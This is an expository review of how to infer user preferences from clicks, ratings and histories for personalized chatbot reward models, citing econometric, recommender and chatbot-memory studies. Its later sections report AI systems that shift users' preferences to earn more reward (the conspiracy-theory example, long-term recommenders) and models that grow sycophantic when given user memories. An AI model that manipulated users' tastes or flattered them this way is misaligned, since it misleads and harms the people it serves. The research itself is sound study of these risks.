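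*When are time-to-event models a waste of time?* (Weng and Engelhard, 2026) tested this restriction on simulated patients. In medical records, the probability of a diagnosis is the probability that a patient has or will develop the condition times the probability that doctors detect it before the records end. The table shows how well three models identified the patients with the condition, measured by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A model trained on the true outcomes scored 0.90.

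| | Detection depends on the patient | Detection equally likely for all |
|---|---|---|
| Two models, all features in both | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| Two models, detection restricted to the right features | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Undiagnosed patients treated as healthy | 0.81 | 0.90 |

Without the restriction, the model of detection often learned who had the condition. When detection was equally likely for everyone, a case that resembles ImplicitRM's simulation, the results were worse than guessing. The restriction solved the problem, but in these tests the researchers knew which features affected detection.

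Restricting the form of the two functions helps less. *Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data* (Furmańczyk, Mielniczuk and colleagues, 2022) proves that if both probabilities are sigmoids of weighted sums of the features, the data determine the two functions but not which function gives which probability. ImplicitRM's networks are more flexible than this, so the proof doesn't cover them.

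More informative data can replace some of these assumptions. Search engines face a similar problem because people click more on results near the top. *Unidentified and Confounded?* (2025) explains that separating the effect of position from that of relevance typically requires showing the same document in two positions. A chatbot's developer could move the copy button for randomly chosen users. If the copy rate of a response rose from 15% to 30%, users would be acting twice as often, but the share who like it could still be anywhere from 30% to 100%. To find that share, the developer could require a rating from a small random sample of users, which sets $t$ to 1.

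### Thumbs up and thumbs down

Ratings reveal dislikes as well as likes, but people with strong opinions are more likely to give them. In *CausalRM* (March 2026), Wang, Pan and colleagues address this by weighting each rated response according to its propensity, here the probability that a user would give feedback on it. Their loss also models errors in the feedback, such as accidental clicks, and they prove that it is equivalent to the loss for error-free feedback. They report improvements of 32.7% on HarmBench and 49.2% on WildGuardMix, both safety benchmarks. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* presents a different method, also called CausalRM.

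Weighting works if the propensities are right, but they are hard to estimate when they depend on the opinion itself. Suppose 1,000 users see an answer, 30 click thumbs up and 70 click thumbs down. If we assume a propensity of 10% for everyone, each rating counts ten times, which gives an estimate of 300 satisfied users. But the log would look the same if 600 users were satisfied and 5% of them clicked, while 400 were dissatisfied and 17.5% of them clicked. The correct weights would then differ between the two groups, and we can't calculate them from the log because it doesn't contain the opinions of the 900 users who didn't click.

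*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) describes this as two equations with three unknowns: the share of good answers, how often satisfied users react, and how often dissatisfied users react. The paper adds rough prior knowledge about the two reaction rates and simulates feedback on answers of known quality.

| | Estimated share of good answers |
|---|---|
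| True share | 62% |
| Raw feedback | 26% |
| Weighted by each topic's feedback rate | 38% |
| With prior knowledge of reaction rates | 55% (95% interval 38% to 72%) |

The prior knowledge was favorable because it put the typical reaction rate of satisfied users at 7%, the simulation's average. When satisfied and dissatisfied users reacted equally often, the same method was off by 12.5 points, while simple weighting was almost exact.

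A model that assumed equal reaction rates predicted the feedback nearly as well as the one with prior knowledge, yet its estimate of quality was off by 26 points. Accuracy in predicting reactions is therefore a poor criterion for choosing a correction. Morandi and Viswanathan recommend testing on simulated data with known quality and checking the result against a small set of human-rated answers.

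### Taste and temperament

ImplicitRM and CausalRM score a prompt and a response without regard to the user. Suppose a chatbot gives detailed or brief answers at random to two kinds of users:

| | Frequent copiers | Rare copiers | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of users | 20% | 80% | 100% |
| Share of liked answers they copy | 50% | 5% | – |
| Like detailed answers | 80% | 40% | 48% |
| Like brief answers | 40% | 80% | 72% |
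| Copy detailed answers | 40% | 2% | 9.6% |
| Copy brief answers | 20% | 4% | 7.2% |

Most users prefer brief answers, but detailed ones get more copies because the people who like them copy more. Knowing the average inclination to act, 14% here, doesn't help, because dividing both copy rates by it leaves detailed answers ahead. ImplicitRM's independence assumption fails because liking and acting both depend on the user, who is missing from the model. *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) notes that such data are impossible to model unless the missing variables become available.

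Adding the user's history solves only part of the problem. If a user copies a constant share of the answers they like, that user's preferences can be ranked correctly from their history. But a user who copies 3% of all answers may like 60% of them and rarely copy, or like only 3% and copy all of those. A personalized reward model that compares users could therefore underestimate how satisfied a user is if they rarely copy the answers they like.

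Even the ranking can be wrong if one person reacts differently to different kinds of answers. A programmer might copy code into an editor but read explanations on the screen. Ranking answers by how often she copies them would put code first, even if she values the explanations more. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) reports that people's goals and digital skills may affect which kinds of feedback they give, and that some users deliberately change their behavior to influence what a system recommends.

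Comparisons between two responses avoid some of this, because a user's general readiness to react doesn't favor either one. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* estimates individual tastes from such comparisons, in which users can also reject both responses. It finds that a user with average tastes prefers a response with a table 54% of the time, while 42% of users prefer the same response without one. For single reactions, Morandi and Viswanathan estimate separate rates for each topic but not for each user. There seem to be no reward models yet that learn how readily each user reacts.

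Such a model would need some feedback that doesn't depend on how readily the user reacts. If the quiet user above rated 20 randomly chosen answers and liked 12, the developer could estimate that she likes 60% of answers, with a standard error of 11 percentage points, and copies about 5% of the ones she likes. The programmer would have to rate code and explanations separately, since her copying rate differs between them.

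## Habit or stable taste

Even if a chatbot's log recorded every user's honest opinion of every answer, it would not be enough to determine the effect of past exposure. A user who got detailed answers all year and now prefers them may have liked detail from the start, or she may have got used to it. Economists call lasting differences between people *heterogeneity* and the effect of an earlier choice or experience on the next choice *state dependence*.

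Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, uses unemployment to show why the distinction matters. People who have been unemployed are more likely than others to be unemployed again. If unemployment itself harms their prospects, preventing it this year also lowers unemployment in later years. If the pattern arises only because some people are more prone to unemployment, prevention has no lasting benefit. Heckman calls the link between past and future *spurious* state dependence when it only reflects such differences between people.

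He illustrates this with urns. Each person repeatedly draws a ball from their own urn and puts it back, and a red ball means the event happens. If the urns differ in their share of red balls but never change, there is only heterogeneity. If all urns start the same and every red draw adds more red balls, there is true state dependence. In both cases, people who drew red before are more likely to draw red again.

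### Two worlds with the same repeat rate

Suppose a chatbot offers a detailed and a brief answer to every request, and the user picks one. In the *taste world*, half the users choose the detailed answer 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, regardless of what they chose before. In the *habit world*, every user makes the first choice at random and then repeats the previous choice 82% of the time.

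Users in the taste world also repeat their last choice $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 82\%$ of the time. A reward model given only the last choice would therefore learn the same probabilities in both worlds, an 82% chance of choosing detail after a detailed answer and an 18% chance after a brief one.

Now suppose the chatbot gives everyone a detailed answer once, without offering a choice, and that receiving an answer has the same effect as choosing it. In the taste world, 50% of users choose detail at the next request, as they would have anyway. In the habit world, 82% do, then 70% and 63% at the following two requests. If everyone had received a brief answer instead, only 18% of users in the habit world would choose detail next. The effect of the last answer on the next choice is therefore 0 in the taste world and 64 percentage points in the habit world.

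Longer records distinguish these two worlds. The table shows how many of 1,000 users would make each sequence of three choices. The sequences with mostly brief answers have the same frequencies.

| Three choices in a row | Taste world | Habit world |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed, detailed, detailed | 365 | 336 |
| Detailed, detailed, brief | 45 | 74 |
| Detailed, brief, detailed | 45 | 16 |
| Brief, detailed, detailed | 45 | 74 |

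After two detailed choices, the third is detailed 89% of the time in the taste world and 82% of the time in the habit world. The rates differ because each further choice in the taste world adds evidence about which kind of user this is, while only the last choice affects the next one in the habit world.

The order of a user's choices also helps distinguish habit from stable taste. If taste is stable, order doesn't matter, so among users who chose the detailed answer two times out of three, all three possible orders are equally common. If users choose by habit, they rarely switch away and straight back, so the order with the detailed answers first and last is less common than the other two.

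Heckman's data on the employment of married women allow the same check. Of the 332 women who were 30 to 44 years old in 1968, 49 worked in exactly two of the years from 1968 to 1970. If the order of the years didn't matter, about 16 of them would have skipped the middle year, but only 5 did. Fixed differences between the women can't explain this shortfall by themselves.

### Tastes that drift

The same pattern could arise without habit if tastes change for reasons unrelated to past choices. In a *drift world*, every user wants either detail or brevity at any given time and always chooses accordingly. Between requests, 18% of users change their minds, whatever answers they got. Users again repeat their last choice 82% of the time, and every series of choices is exactly as likely as in the habit world, so even an unlimited log of choices can't distinguish the two. But in the drift world, giving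 a user a different answer would not affect their next choice.

Lasting circumstances have the same effect as drifting tastes. A user might want detail throughout March because she is writing a thesis, and brevity in April because she is traveling and reads on her phone. Heckman models such cases with another urn, in which someone replaces a random portion of the balls after each draw, whatever color was drawn. Earlier draws then help predict later ones, but less so as the time between them grows.

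His statistical model allows for both drift and state dependence. In simplified form, woman $i$ works in year $t$ if

$$Z_{it}\beta + \delta \sum_{t'<t} d_{it'} + \varepsilon_{it} > 0$$

where $Z_{it}$ contains recorded conditions such as the number of children and the local unemployment rate, $d_{it'}$ is 1 if she worked in year $t'$, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ stands for everything unrecorded. The coefficient $\delta$ measures state dependence.

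For women aged 45 to 59, the unrecorded influences on work had an estimated correlation of 0.92 between neighboring years and 0.85 between years two apart. A permanent difference between women would give the same correlation however many years apart the measurements were, so some of these influences seem to have changed over time. Heckman still found that past work made present work more likely in this group. For the younger women, the evidence for this effect was weak. Methods that controlled poorly for differences between women greatly overstated the effect of past work.

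The model can separate drift from state dependence only under two further assumptions. The first is that $\varepsilon$ is normally distributed, and the second is that last year's unemployment rate affects whether a woman works this year only through whether she worked last year. The unemployment rate then changes her past choice without changing her tastes, and a record of choices alone contains no such variable.

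### Loyalty to a brand of margarine

Prices can play the same role in shopping data. Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi (2010), in *State dependence and alternative explanations for consumer inertia*, studied why households keep buying the same brand. Their data on margarine cover 429 households in Denver that bought one of four leading brands between January 1993 and March 1995, 16.7 times on average. In the model, the value of brand $j$ to household $h$ is

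$$u_{hj} = \beta_{hj} - \alpha_h p_j + \gamma_h \mathbf{1}\{s_h = j\} + \varepsilon_{hj}$$

Here $\beta_{hj}$ is household $h$'s lasting taste for brand $j$, $p_j$ is the brand's price, $s_h$ is the brand the household bought last, and $\gamma_h$ is the extra value of buying that brand again.

Each household has its own coefficients, and the model lets their distribution take many shapes. If the model couldn't represent how much households differ, $\gamma$ would absorb some of the difference. Dubé and colleagues found that the inertia remained after they controlled flexibly for taste, and that taste shocks carrying over from one purchase to the next didn't explain it.

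Prices can help separate habit from drifting tastes. Suppose a household that usually buys one brand switches to another because it is on sale. The sale didn't change the household's tastes, so habit would give it a reason to stay with the new brand when the price goes back up, but drifting tastes would not.

State dependence can have several causes. Dubé and colleagues considered three: loyalty, in which buying a brand makes the household like it more; the effort of searching for alternatives; and learning about a brand by using it. Their data were consistent with loyalty but not with search or learning. Similarly, a chatbot user who keeps choosing detailed answers may have come to like them, or she may never have seen a good brief one.

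### Where the record begins

Most records start long after the person's first choice. A household that buys the same brand throughout the record may have a strong taste for it, or may have been loyal to it since before the record began. Heckman calls this the problem of *initial conditions*.

*State-Dependent Demand Estimation with Initial Conditions Correction* (Simonov, Dubé and colleagues, 2019) shows how much the split between habit and taste depends on what researchers assume about purchases made before the data begin. One common shortcut is to assume that no household was loyal to any brand at the start, which attributes too much of the later repetition to taste. Another is to treat the first recorded purchase as the initial loyalty and assume that it is unrelated to taste, which attributes too much to habit. The corrected method estimates which brand a household with given tastes would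 probably have bought last before the data begin, taking prices into account.

The table gives the average $\gamma$ from simulations of up to 2,000 households, where the true average is 1, and from the Denver data.

| Assumption about initial loyalty | Simulation, 5 purchases | Simulation, 100 purchases | Denver |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| Unrelated to taste | 4.17 | 1.06 | 3.10 |
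| Depends on taste and prices | 1.04 | 1.05 | 1.14 |

Having bought a brand last time doubles an average Denver household's odds of choosing it over another under the lowest estimate, triples them under the corrected one, and multiplies them by 22 under the highest. The 2010 study assumed no initial loyalty, so its estimate was about 40% too low if the corrected estimate is right. Its finding that loyalty exists still holds, because all three estimates are well above zero. In simulations without any state dependence, both shortcuts gave estimates close to zero.

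The correction assumes that prices and choices had settled into a stable pattern before the record began. Simonov and colleagues consider this plausible for established groceries, but it is less plausible for a chatbot that has new users and changes with every update. The initial conditions problem could also be severe for personalized reward models, which may receive only a short extract from a user's past.

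### When a system shapes the history

A recommender chooses what to show each user, often based on that user's history, so its choices partly determine what enters that history next.

*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) models how two million Netflix users value about 7,000 titles. A title's value to a user depends on the user's current preferences, which the model computes from everything the user has watched, plus a bonus if Netflix recommends the title. This separates the effect of a recommendation from the user's preferences at that moment, but it doesn't separate stable tastes from the effects of earlier viewing, because both enter the model through the viewing history. Zielnicki and colleagues say they care more about how preferences evolve than about separating the two.

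An experiment tested the model by randomly making some categories of titles more visible and others less so. The model's predictions of where viewers would go instead had a correlation of 0.86 with the results. This is good evidence about how recommendations redirect viewing, but it doesn't show how viewing changes taste. A personalized reward model that uses a user's history has the same limitation.

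A system's choices are in one respect easier to study than a user's. When tastes drift, a user's choice reflects her current taste, which also affects her next choice. Researchers can avoid this problem when they study a chatbot's choice of answer, provided they have all the information the system used and the system sometimes gave similar users different answers. The same conditions applied in the Criteo studies.

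*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews psychological evidence that choosing can change preferences. In the studies, people came to value an option more after choosing it and less after rejecting it, most often when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. If the same is true of chatbot users, asking them to compare two answers could change the preferences that the comparison is supposed to measure. But a choice can also reveal a slight preference that an earlier rating missed, so some apparent changes may be preexisting heterogeneity.

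### Estimating and penalizing shifts in preferences

A system that maximizes long-term engagement can increase it by changing what its users like. If fans of one topic click more reliably than other users, the system can get more clicks by turning users into fans of that topic. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes predicting such shifts before deploying a recommender, and training it to avoid them.

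Their method represents a user's preferences at time $t$ as a vector $u_t$ and an item as a vector $x$, so that $u_t \cdot x$ is the item's value to the user. Logs contain only the items shown and chosen, so the method assumes a known formula for how preferences lead to choices. A neural network estimates the user's next preferences from the history, and training adjusts the network until the formula predicts the recorded choices well. To test a new recommender, researchers let it show items to the simulated user, sample a choice, add that choice to the history, and repeat.

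A prediction of how preferences will change doesn't say whether the change is bad. Carroll and colleagues therefore compare it with two changes they consider relatively safe. One is no change at all. The other is the *natural shift*, the way preferences would have developed without the recommender, which they approximate with a recommender that shows random items. The penalized objective values each chosen item $x_t$ by three sets of preferences:

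$$E\Big[\sum_t x_t \cdot \big(u_t + \nu_1 u_0 + \nu_2 u_t^{\text{rnd}}\big)\Big]$$

Here $u_t$ is what the user prefers under the new recommender, $u_0$ is what they preferred at the start, and $u_t^{\text{rnd}}$ is what they would prefer after seeing random items. The weights $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ were both 1 in the experiments.

Carroll and colleagues tested the approach on simulated users who tend to adopt preferences that are easier to satisfy. The next table shows the total value of the chosen items according to each set of preferences. Short-term recommenders maximize the value of the next choice, and long-term ones maximize the value of the whole series.

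| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-term, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The ordinary long-term recommender satisfied the preferences it had given users, but its recommendations had slightly negative value under their original preferences. The penalty prevented most of this. It also reduced engagement by 30%, which is more than the "slight expense" the paper mentions. The penalized recommenders' high sums are unsurprising, since the sum is their objective.

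The long-term penalized recommender still reached a sum of 15.52 when it was trained on the learned model of users instead of the simulated users. The user model had learned from 7,500 logged series of ten choices, so in this setting the logs contained enough information to predict how preferences would respond to a new recommender. The setting was favorable because the simulated recommenders used only the recorded history, and outside influences such as friends or news reports did not change the users' tastes.

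Carroll and colleagues also designed the simulation so that the recommender would benefit from manipulating users. They acknowledge that real users are more complicated and that nobody had measured how much undesirable influence occurs in practice. The random recommender is a debatable baseline because its effect depends on what the catalog contains. If most available videos are about celebrities, the "natural" shift may be toward celebrities.

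### Which preferences to serve

In the taste world, users have the same preferences with or without the chatbot, so it is right for a reward model to serve their current ones. In the habit world, a user who has just received a detailed answer chooses detail 82% of the time, but she would have been undecided without that answer. A reward model could serve her current preference for detail or treat her as undecided.

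*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this choice with a model in which an AI system's actions can change how a person evaluates outcomes. In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. The system loses 100 points at first because Bob objects, but once he believes the theories, it gains 100 points for each further one. If the system maximizes the sum of Bob's satisfaction at each moment, converting him produces a net gain from the third step onward.

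The paper compares eight possible objectives and finds problems with all of them.

| Preferences that count | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The user's at each moment | Rewards making the user easier to satisfy |
| The user's at the end | Ignores earlier objections to being influenced |
| The user's at the start | Can lock the user into old preferences |
| Those the user would have had without the system | Gives up on helping the user develop better ones |
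| The user's at each moment, with any influence on them forbidden | May leave the system almost nothing to do |
| The user's right now, ignoring later consequences | Can still reward clickbait |
| One set considered correct | Someone has to decide which set is correct |
| All sets the user could come to have, each of which must favor the system over inaction | May permit only inaction |

Keeping a personalized reward model fixed resembles optimizing for the user's initial preferences. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Charlie, whose therapy chatbot learns a reward model from his current preferences. If Charlie endorses unhealthy thought patterns at that point, the chatbot may keep encouraging them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Retraining the reward model later may not help, because the chatbot may already have reinforced the preferences Charlie expresses.

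One argument for using a person's current preferences is that she has to live with the result. If someone learned to program with a chatbot's help and now prefers code to explanations, it would be strange to keep treating her as a beginner because she would have remained one without it. Tutors and therapists, too, are supposed to influence people. Using the preferences she would have had without the chatbot also requires estimating them, and the drift world shows that a log of choices may not be enough to do that.

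The argument against judging a system by a user's current preferences is that the system can shape those preferences to favor itself, so Bob's later satisfaction is weak evidence that the conspiracy theories were good for him. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) makes a related criticism, that personalization treats the user's currently inferred preferences as a fixed target and so fails to account for changes in the user or in society.

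Kanwal and Tran want developers to govern how systems influence preferences over time, rather than choose one moment's preferences as the target. Users should be able to endorse the changes on reflection and keep their ability to act for themselves. Kanwal and Tran point out that schools and public health campaigns already shape preferences deliberately. This view can distinguish the programming student from Bob, but developers would need a way to measure reflective endorsement that the system can't also influence.

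Even knowing every causal effect wouldn't settle the dispute. Carroll and colleagues note that the influence on Bob may seem desirable if the story changes but the numbers in the model stay the same. If Bob were afraid of exercise and the system got him to start running, his initial objection could also subtract 100 points and each later run could add 100. Most people would probably judge that case differently, although the effect of past exposure is the same.

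## Experiments that change the history

An experimenter can change a user's history to learn how the user would respond after a different past, or change the system's record of that history to learn how the system would treat the user without that record. Changing the record is easier, and companies and researchers have done it with real users.

### A day without personal data

Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, normally chooses the products on its homepage based on each customer's past browsing, clicks and purchases. On an ordinary day in the summer of 2019, it stopped using personal data for a randomly chosen group of customers and showed them popular products instead. In *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce*, Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) used this experiment on 555,800 customers to estimate what such data are worth to an online shop.

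Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) analyzed the same experiment in *How Recommendation Affects Customer Search*. Customers clicked on 4.5% of the recommended products when the system used their data and on 1.1% when it didn't. Without the data, sales from the recommendations fell by 81%. Small and medium-sized sellers lost 90% of these sales and leading sellers lost 79%, according to CKGSB (2024), the business school where Sun teaches.

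Alibaba as a whole lost much less because customers used the search bar more. Extra sales through search made up for 53% of the sales lost on the homepage. Yuan and colleagues also report that purchases through search rose by 6.4%. If this figure refers to the value of sales, search normally brought in nearly seven times as much as the homepage recommendations, and total sales through both fell by about 5%.

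The experiment measures the effect of the history on the model and, through the model, on clicks and sales. The recommender lost its record of customers' past behavior, but their tastes presumably stayed the same. The 81% therefore reflects the value of the history to the system, not its effect on customers' tastes. It may overstate the long-run value, since a shop that could never use personal data would probably develop something better than a list of popular products.

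One result does bear on past exposure. When the homepage didn't use personal data, it showed more than four times as many groceries, and customers then searched for groceries 26% more. Yuan and colleagues conclude that recommendations can create demand. But the homepage may only have reminded people of something they needed, and a one-day experiment can't show whether their tastes changed.

### Automated accounts with real histories

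A viewing history on YouTube reflects both what the viewer wanted and what YouTube recommended. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) tried to separate the two with bots, programs that watch videos from their own accounts. The researchers used 125 real viewing histories from a panel of Americans, deliberately including many from heavy viewers of far-right channels.

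For each history, four bots first watched the same 60 videos as the real person, which gave YouTube the same information about all four. One bot then watched the person's next 60 videos. The other three followed YouTube's recommendations: one always took the top video in the sidebar, one picked at random from the sidebar, and one picked at random from the homepage. Hosseinmardi and colleagues scored each video's partisanship by its channel and defined the user's preference as

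$$\hat y^{\text{pref}} = y^{\text{expr}} - y^{\text{alg}}$$

where $y^{\text{expr}}$ is the score of the videos the person watched and $y^{\text{alg}}$ is the score of those a recommendation-following bot watched. If the averages are 0.20 and 0.08, the person's videos were 0.12 more partisan than the ones YouTube's recommendations led to.

The difference was small for people who watched mostly centrist channels, and it grew with the amount of far-right content in the first 60 videos. Thirty more far-right videos were associated with an increase of 0.06 to 0.09, or about one standard deviation of the partisanship score. On average, following the recommendations led to less partisan videos than these viewers chose themselves.

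In a second experiment, bots watched 30 videos from a far-right viewer's history and then switched to a centrist viewer's. After about 30 more videos, the sidebar looked like a centrist's, but the homepage still showed a few far-right videos after 90. Because the researchers controlled everything the accounts watched, this experiment measures the effect of the history on the model. The first experiment instead compares YouTube's choices with a person's when both start from the same history.

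Calling the difference a preference is more questionable. The real people were seeing YouTube's recommendations when they chose their next 60 videos. If years of recommendations had made someone more partisan, she would choose partisan videos even if YouTube recommended moderate ones, and the method would attribute the whole difference to her preference. The bots can't reveal such an influence because they have no tastes to change. They also compressed months of viewing into two or three days, and the results apply only to YouTube as it was in early 2023.

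*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* describes an experiment with people instead. Participants watched or skipped a political video and then chose the next from four options, up to five videos in all. One algorithm mostly offered videos with the same slant as the previous video, and the other offered an equal mix. This design does address past exposure, because it measures participants' attitudes afterwards, but only after a single sitting.

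### Chatbots that remember the user

Experiments with chatbots have mostly tested whether a user's history makes a model more *sycophantic*, meaning that it agrees with or flatters the user when it shouldn't. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of real conversations from 38 students, who sent an average of 90 messages each. They then asked five models for advice about ten personal conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts by people whom other users had judged to be in the wrong.

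The models answered with no history, with a student's conversations, or with a short memory profile that a language model had extracted from those conversations. The table shows how often the answers did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong, and how many percentage points each kind of history added to that rate.

| | No history | Conversations | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
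| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

The profiles came with an instruction to personalize the answer, which may explain part of their larger effect. Some of the conversations' effect is also unrelated to the student, since unrelated synthetic conversations of the same length added 5 points for GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama. The regression behind these figures estimates the changes for participants who were neither men nor liberals (8 of the 38), although it found no significant differences by gender or politics.

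Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, using 14 models and 3,298 messages from invented users. They counted agreement as a failure only when the user's claim called for correction or qualification. Placing the user's profile directly before the message raised the failure rate by 7 percentage points. Conversations from a different invented user also raised it, while long analytical text lowered it slightly. This suggests that a personal conversation can make a model more agreeable even when it comes from another user.

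Accurate memories can also lead to wrong answers. In tests described in *Memadapter* (2026), adding accurate and relevant memories lowered models' accuracy from 96.0% to 77.3%. Of the answers that had been correct, 19.4% became wrong, which accounts for nearly all of the drop, and all of these errors followed the memory. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) compares full chat histories with three commercial-style memory systems using a similar measure, the share of correct answers that switch to the option the history favors.

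Such tests need a comparison without memory. *PersistBench* (2026) found that five models still failed about 30% of the time when they received no memories. The language model judging the answers received the memories in both conditions, so it may have counted some answers as sycophantic because they happened to match a belief the tested model had never received.

All these tests measure the effect on the model. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether users notice. In the trial, 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks, and the chatbot was randomly given or denied access to each participant's earlier chats. Access had no detectable effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful participants found the chatbot. This contrasts sharply with the result on Alibaba's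 homepage, perhaps because chatbot users say what they want in the prompt, much as Alibaba's customers did in the search bar.

### Changing what people experience

The same trial also varied the chatbot's style, from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. In the first session, participants rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the difference was 4 points. The trial assigned styles at random, so participants' initial tastes can't explain the change.

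This is evidence that past exposure has an effect, but participants rated only the style they had been getting, so the trial doesn't show whether someone used to a warm chatbot would choose a warm or a cold answer if offered both.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring a later preference. Over three weeks, 1,364 people either used no chatbot or discussed personal problems with one that was sycophantic, neutral or challenging. The chatbots kept no memory between conversations, so any change over time had to come from the participants and their circumstances rather than from a growing record in the prompt.

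Participants generally preferred to seek advice from friends and family. This preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one, a small effect (0.19 standard deviations). In a separate study, 500 people tried all three styles, and 55% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Offering participants the same choice at the end of the three-week study would have shown whether exposure to a style changes demand for it.

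### A study for personalized reward models

The closest existing preference dataset is *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers invited back 530 people who had rated chatbots for PRISM two years earlier. Each participant wrote prompts, saw answers from four models without knowing which was which, and chose a favorite. One model was trained on that person's earlier ratings, and another on everyone's pooled ratings. Both did better than the other two, an ordinary model and one with a description of the user in its prompt, but the personal model did only slightly better than the pooled one.

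All four models answered the same prompt from the same person, so differences between users can't explain why one model won. The experiment is therefore good evidence of the response's effect, for the prompts that people choose to write. It doesn't show what novices would prefer if they had to ask technical questions, or how earlier answers shaped people's tastes. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) provides longer histories, with a median of 26 conversations from each of 3,603 people, but they also chose what to talk about.

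A more complete study would start with people whose histories are recorded and randomly assign them prompts from a common pool. Each prompt would come with two randomly chosen answers, for example a detailed one and a brief one. Unconfoundedness and overlap would then hold by design, and researchers could compare average verdicts among people with similar histories. Researchers still couldn't assign people's traits, but they could compare how different people judge the same texts.

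A novice may not know what makes a good answer to an assigned prompt that she would never ask herself, so participants should also judge answers to some of their own prompts. If the same person judges similar answers differently depending on who wrote the prompt, results from assigned prompts may not carry over to ordinary use.

Measuring past exposure requires a second stage. For several weeks, a chatbot would give randomly chosen participants mostly detailed answers and the others mostly brief ones. Everyone would then choose between the same prewritten answers. If $Z$ is the assigned style, the effect is

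$$E[L_t(x;y,y') \mid do(Z=\text{detailed})] - E[L_t(x;y,y') \mid do(Z=\text{brief})]$$

With random assignment, the effect of the answering style equals the difference between the groups' average verdicts. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of one exact history, because participants would still write their own prompts and might ask different questions after receiving detailed answers. Repeating the test a month later would show whether the effect lasts.

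The same data would test the reward model. Participants in the detailed group would have histories full of detailed answers because of random assignment, but a model trained on ordinary logs might treat those answers as evidence that the participants prefer detail. If its predictions for the two groups differed by 30 percentage points but their actual choices differed by only 5, the model would be overestimating how much can be inferred about users from those histories.

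Detecting a difference of 5 points requires many participants if people's tastes vary widely. If participants choose as in the taste world, where half choose detail 90% of the time and the rest 10%, a study with one choice per person needs about 1,560 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With 20 choices each, it still needs about 1,030 per group. If everyone also makes 20 choices before the exposure, fewer than 60 per group are enough, provided that tastes don't drift for other reasons. Recording preferences beforehand can therefore reduce the number of participants needed far more than asking additional questions afterwards.

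The PRISM-X participants earned £12 an hour for about 52 minutes each, or roughly £5,500 in total. At that rate, a four-week trial in which 2,028 people each completed 21 sessions of 5 to 10 minutes would cost between £43,000 and £85,000 in participant payments alone. Simulated users would be cheaper, but when GPT-4o simulated the PRISM-X participants, it predicted individual judgments poorly, although it reproduced the overall ranking of the models.

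Participants would have to consent to sharing private conversations and to an attempt to influence their preferences. Jain and colleagues let students delete messages from the record, and six students deleted 14 messages in total. Only about 60% of the people they invited enrolled, and those who decline may have different histories from those who agree. The exposure can also do harm. In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who used the sycophantic chatbot became less satisfied with their real social interactions than those who used the neutral one. Varying the length of answers is probably safer, and researchers could tell participants that styles vary without revealing which one they will get.

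In a short study, researchers may miss slow changes or mistake novelty for a lasting preference, as the shrinking appeal of the warm chatbots suggests, but more participants drop out of a longer one. If people who dislike detailed answers leave the detailed group, the groups are no longer comparable, so researchers would need to follow up with those who stop using the chatbot.

One participant's data can also affect another's results. At Alibaba, customers without personalization were shown popular products, chosen partly based on what everyone else was buying, including customers who still had personalization. In the same way, if a reward model learns from similar users, the detailed answers given to one group could affect the results of the group given brief answers. Freezing the model during the study prevents this, but then the study can't show how a continually updated system affects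 its users. Measuring that effect would require many separate groups of users, each with its own copy of the model, and random assignment of whole groups.
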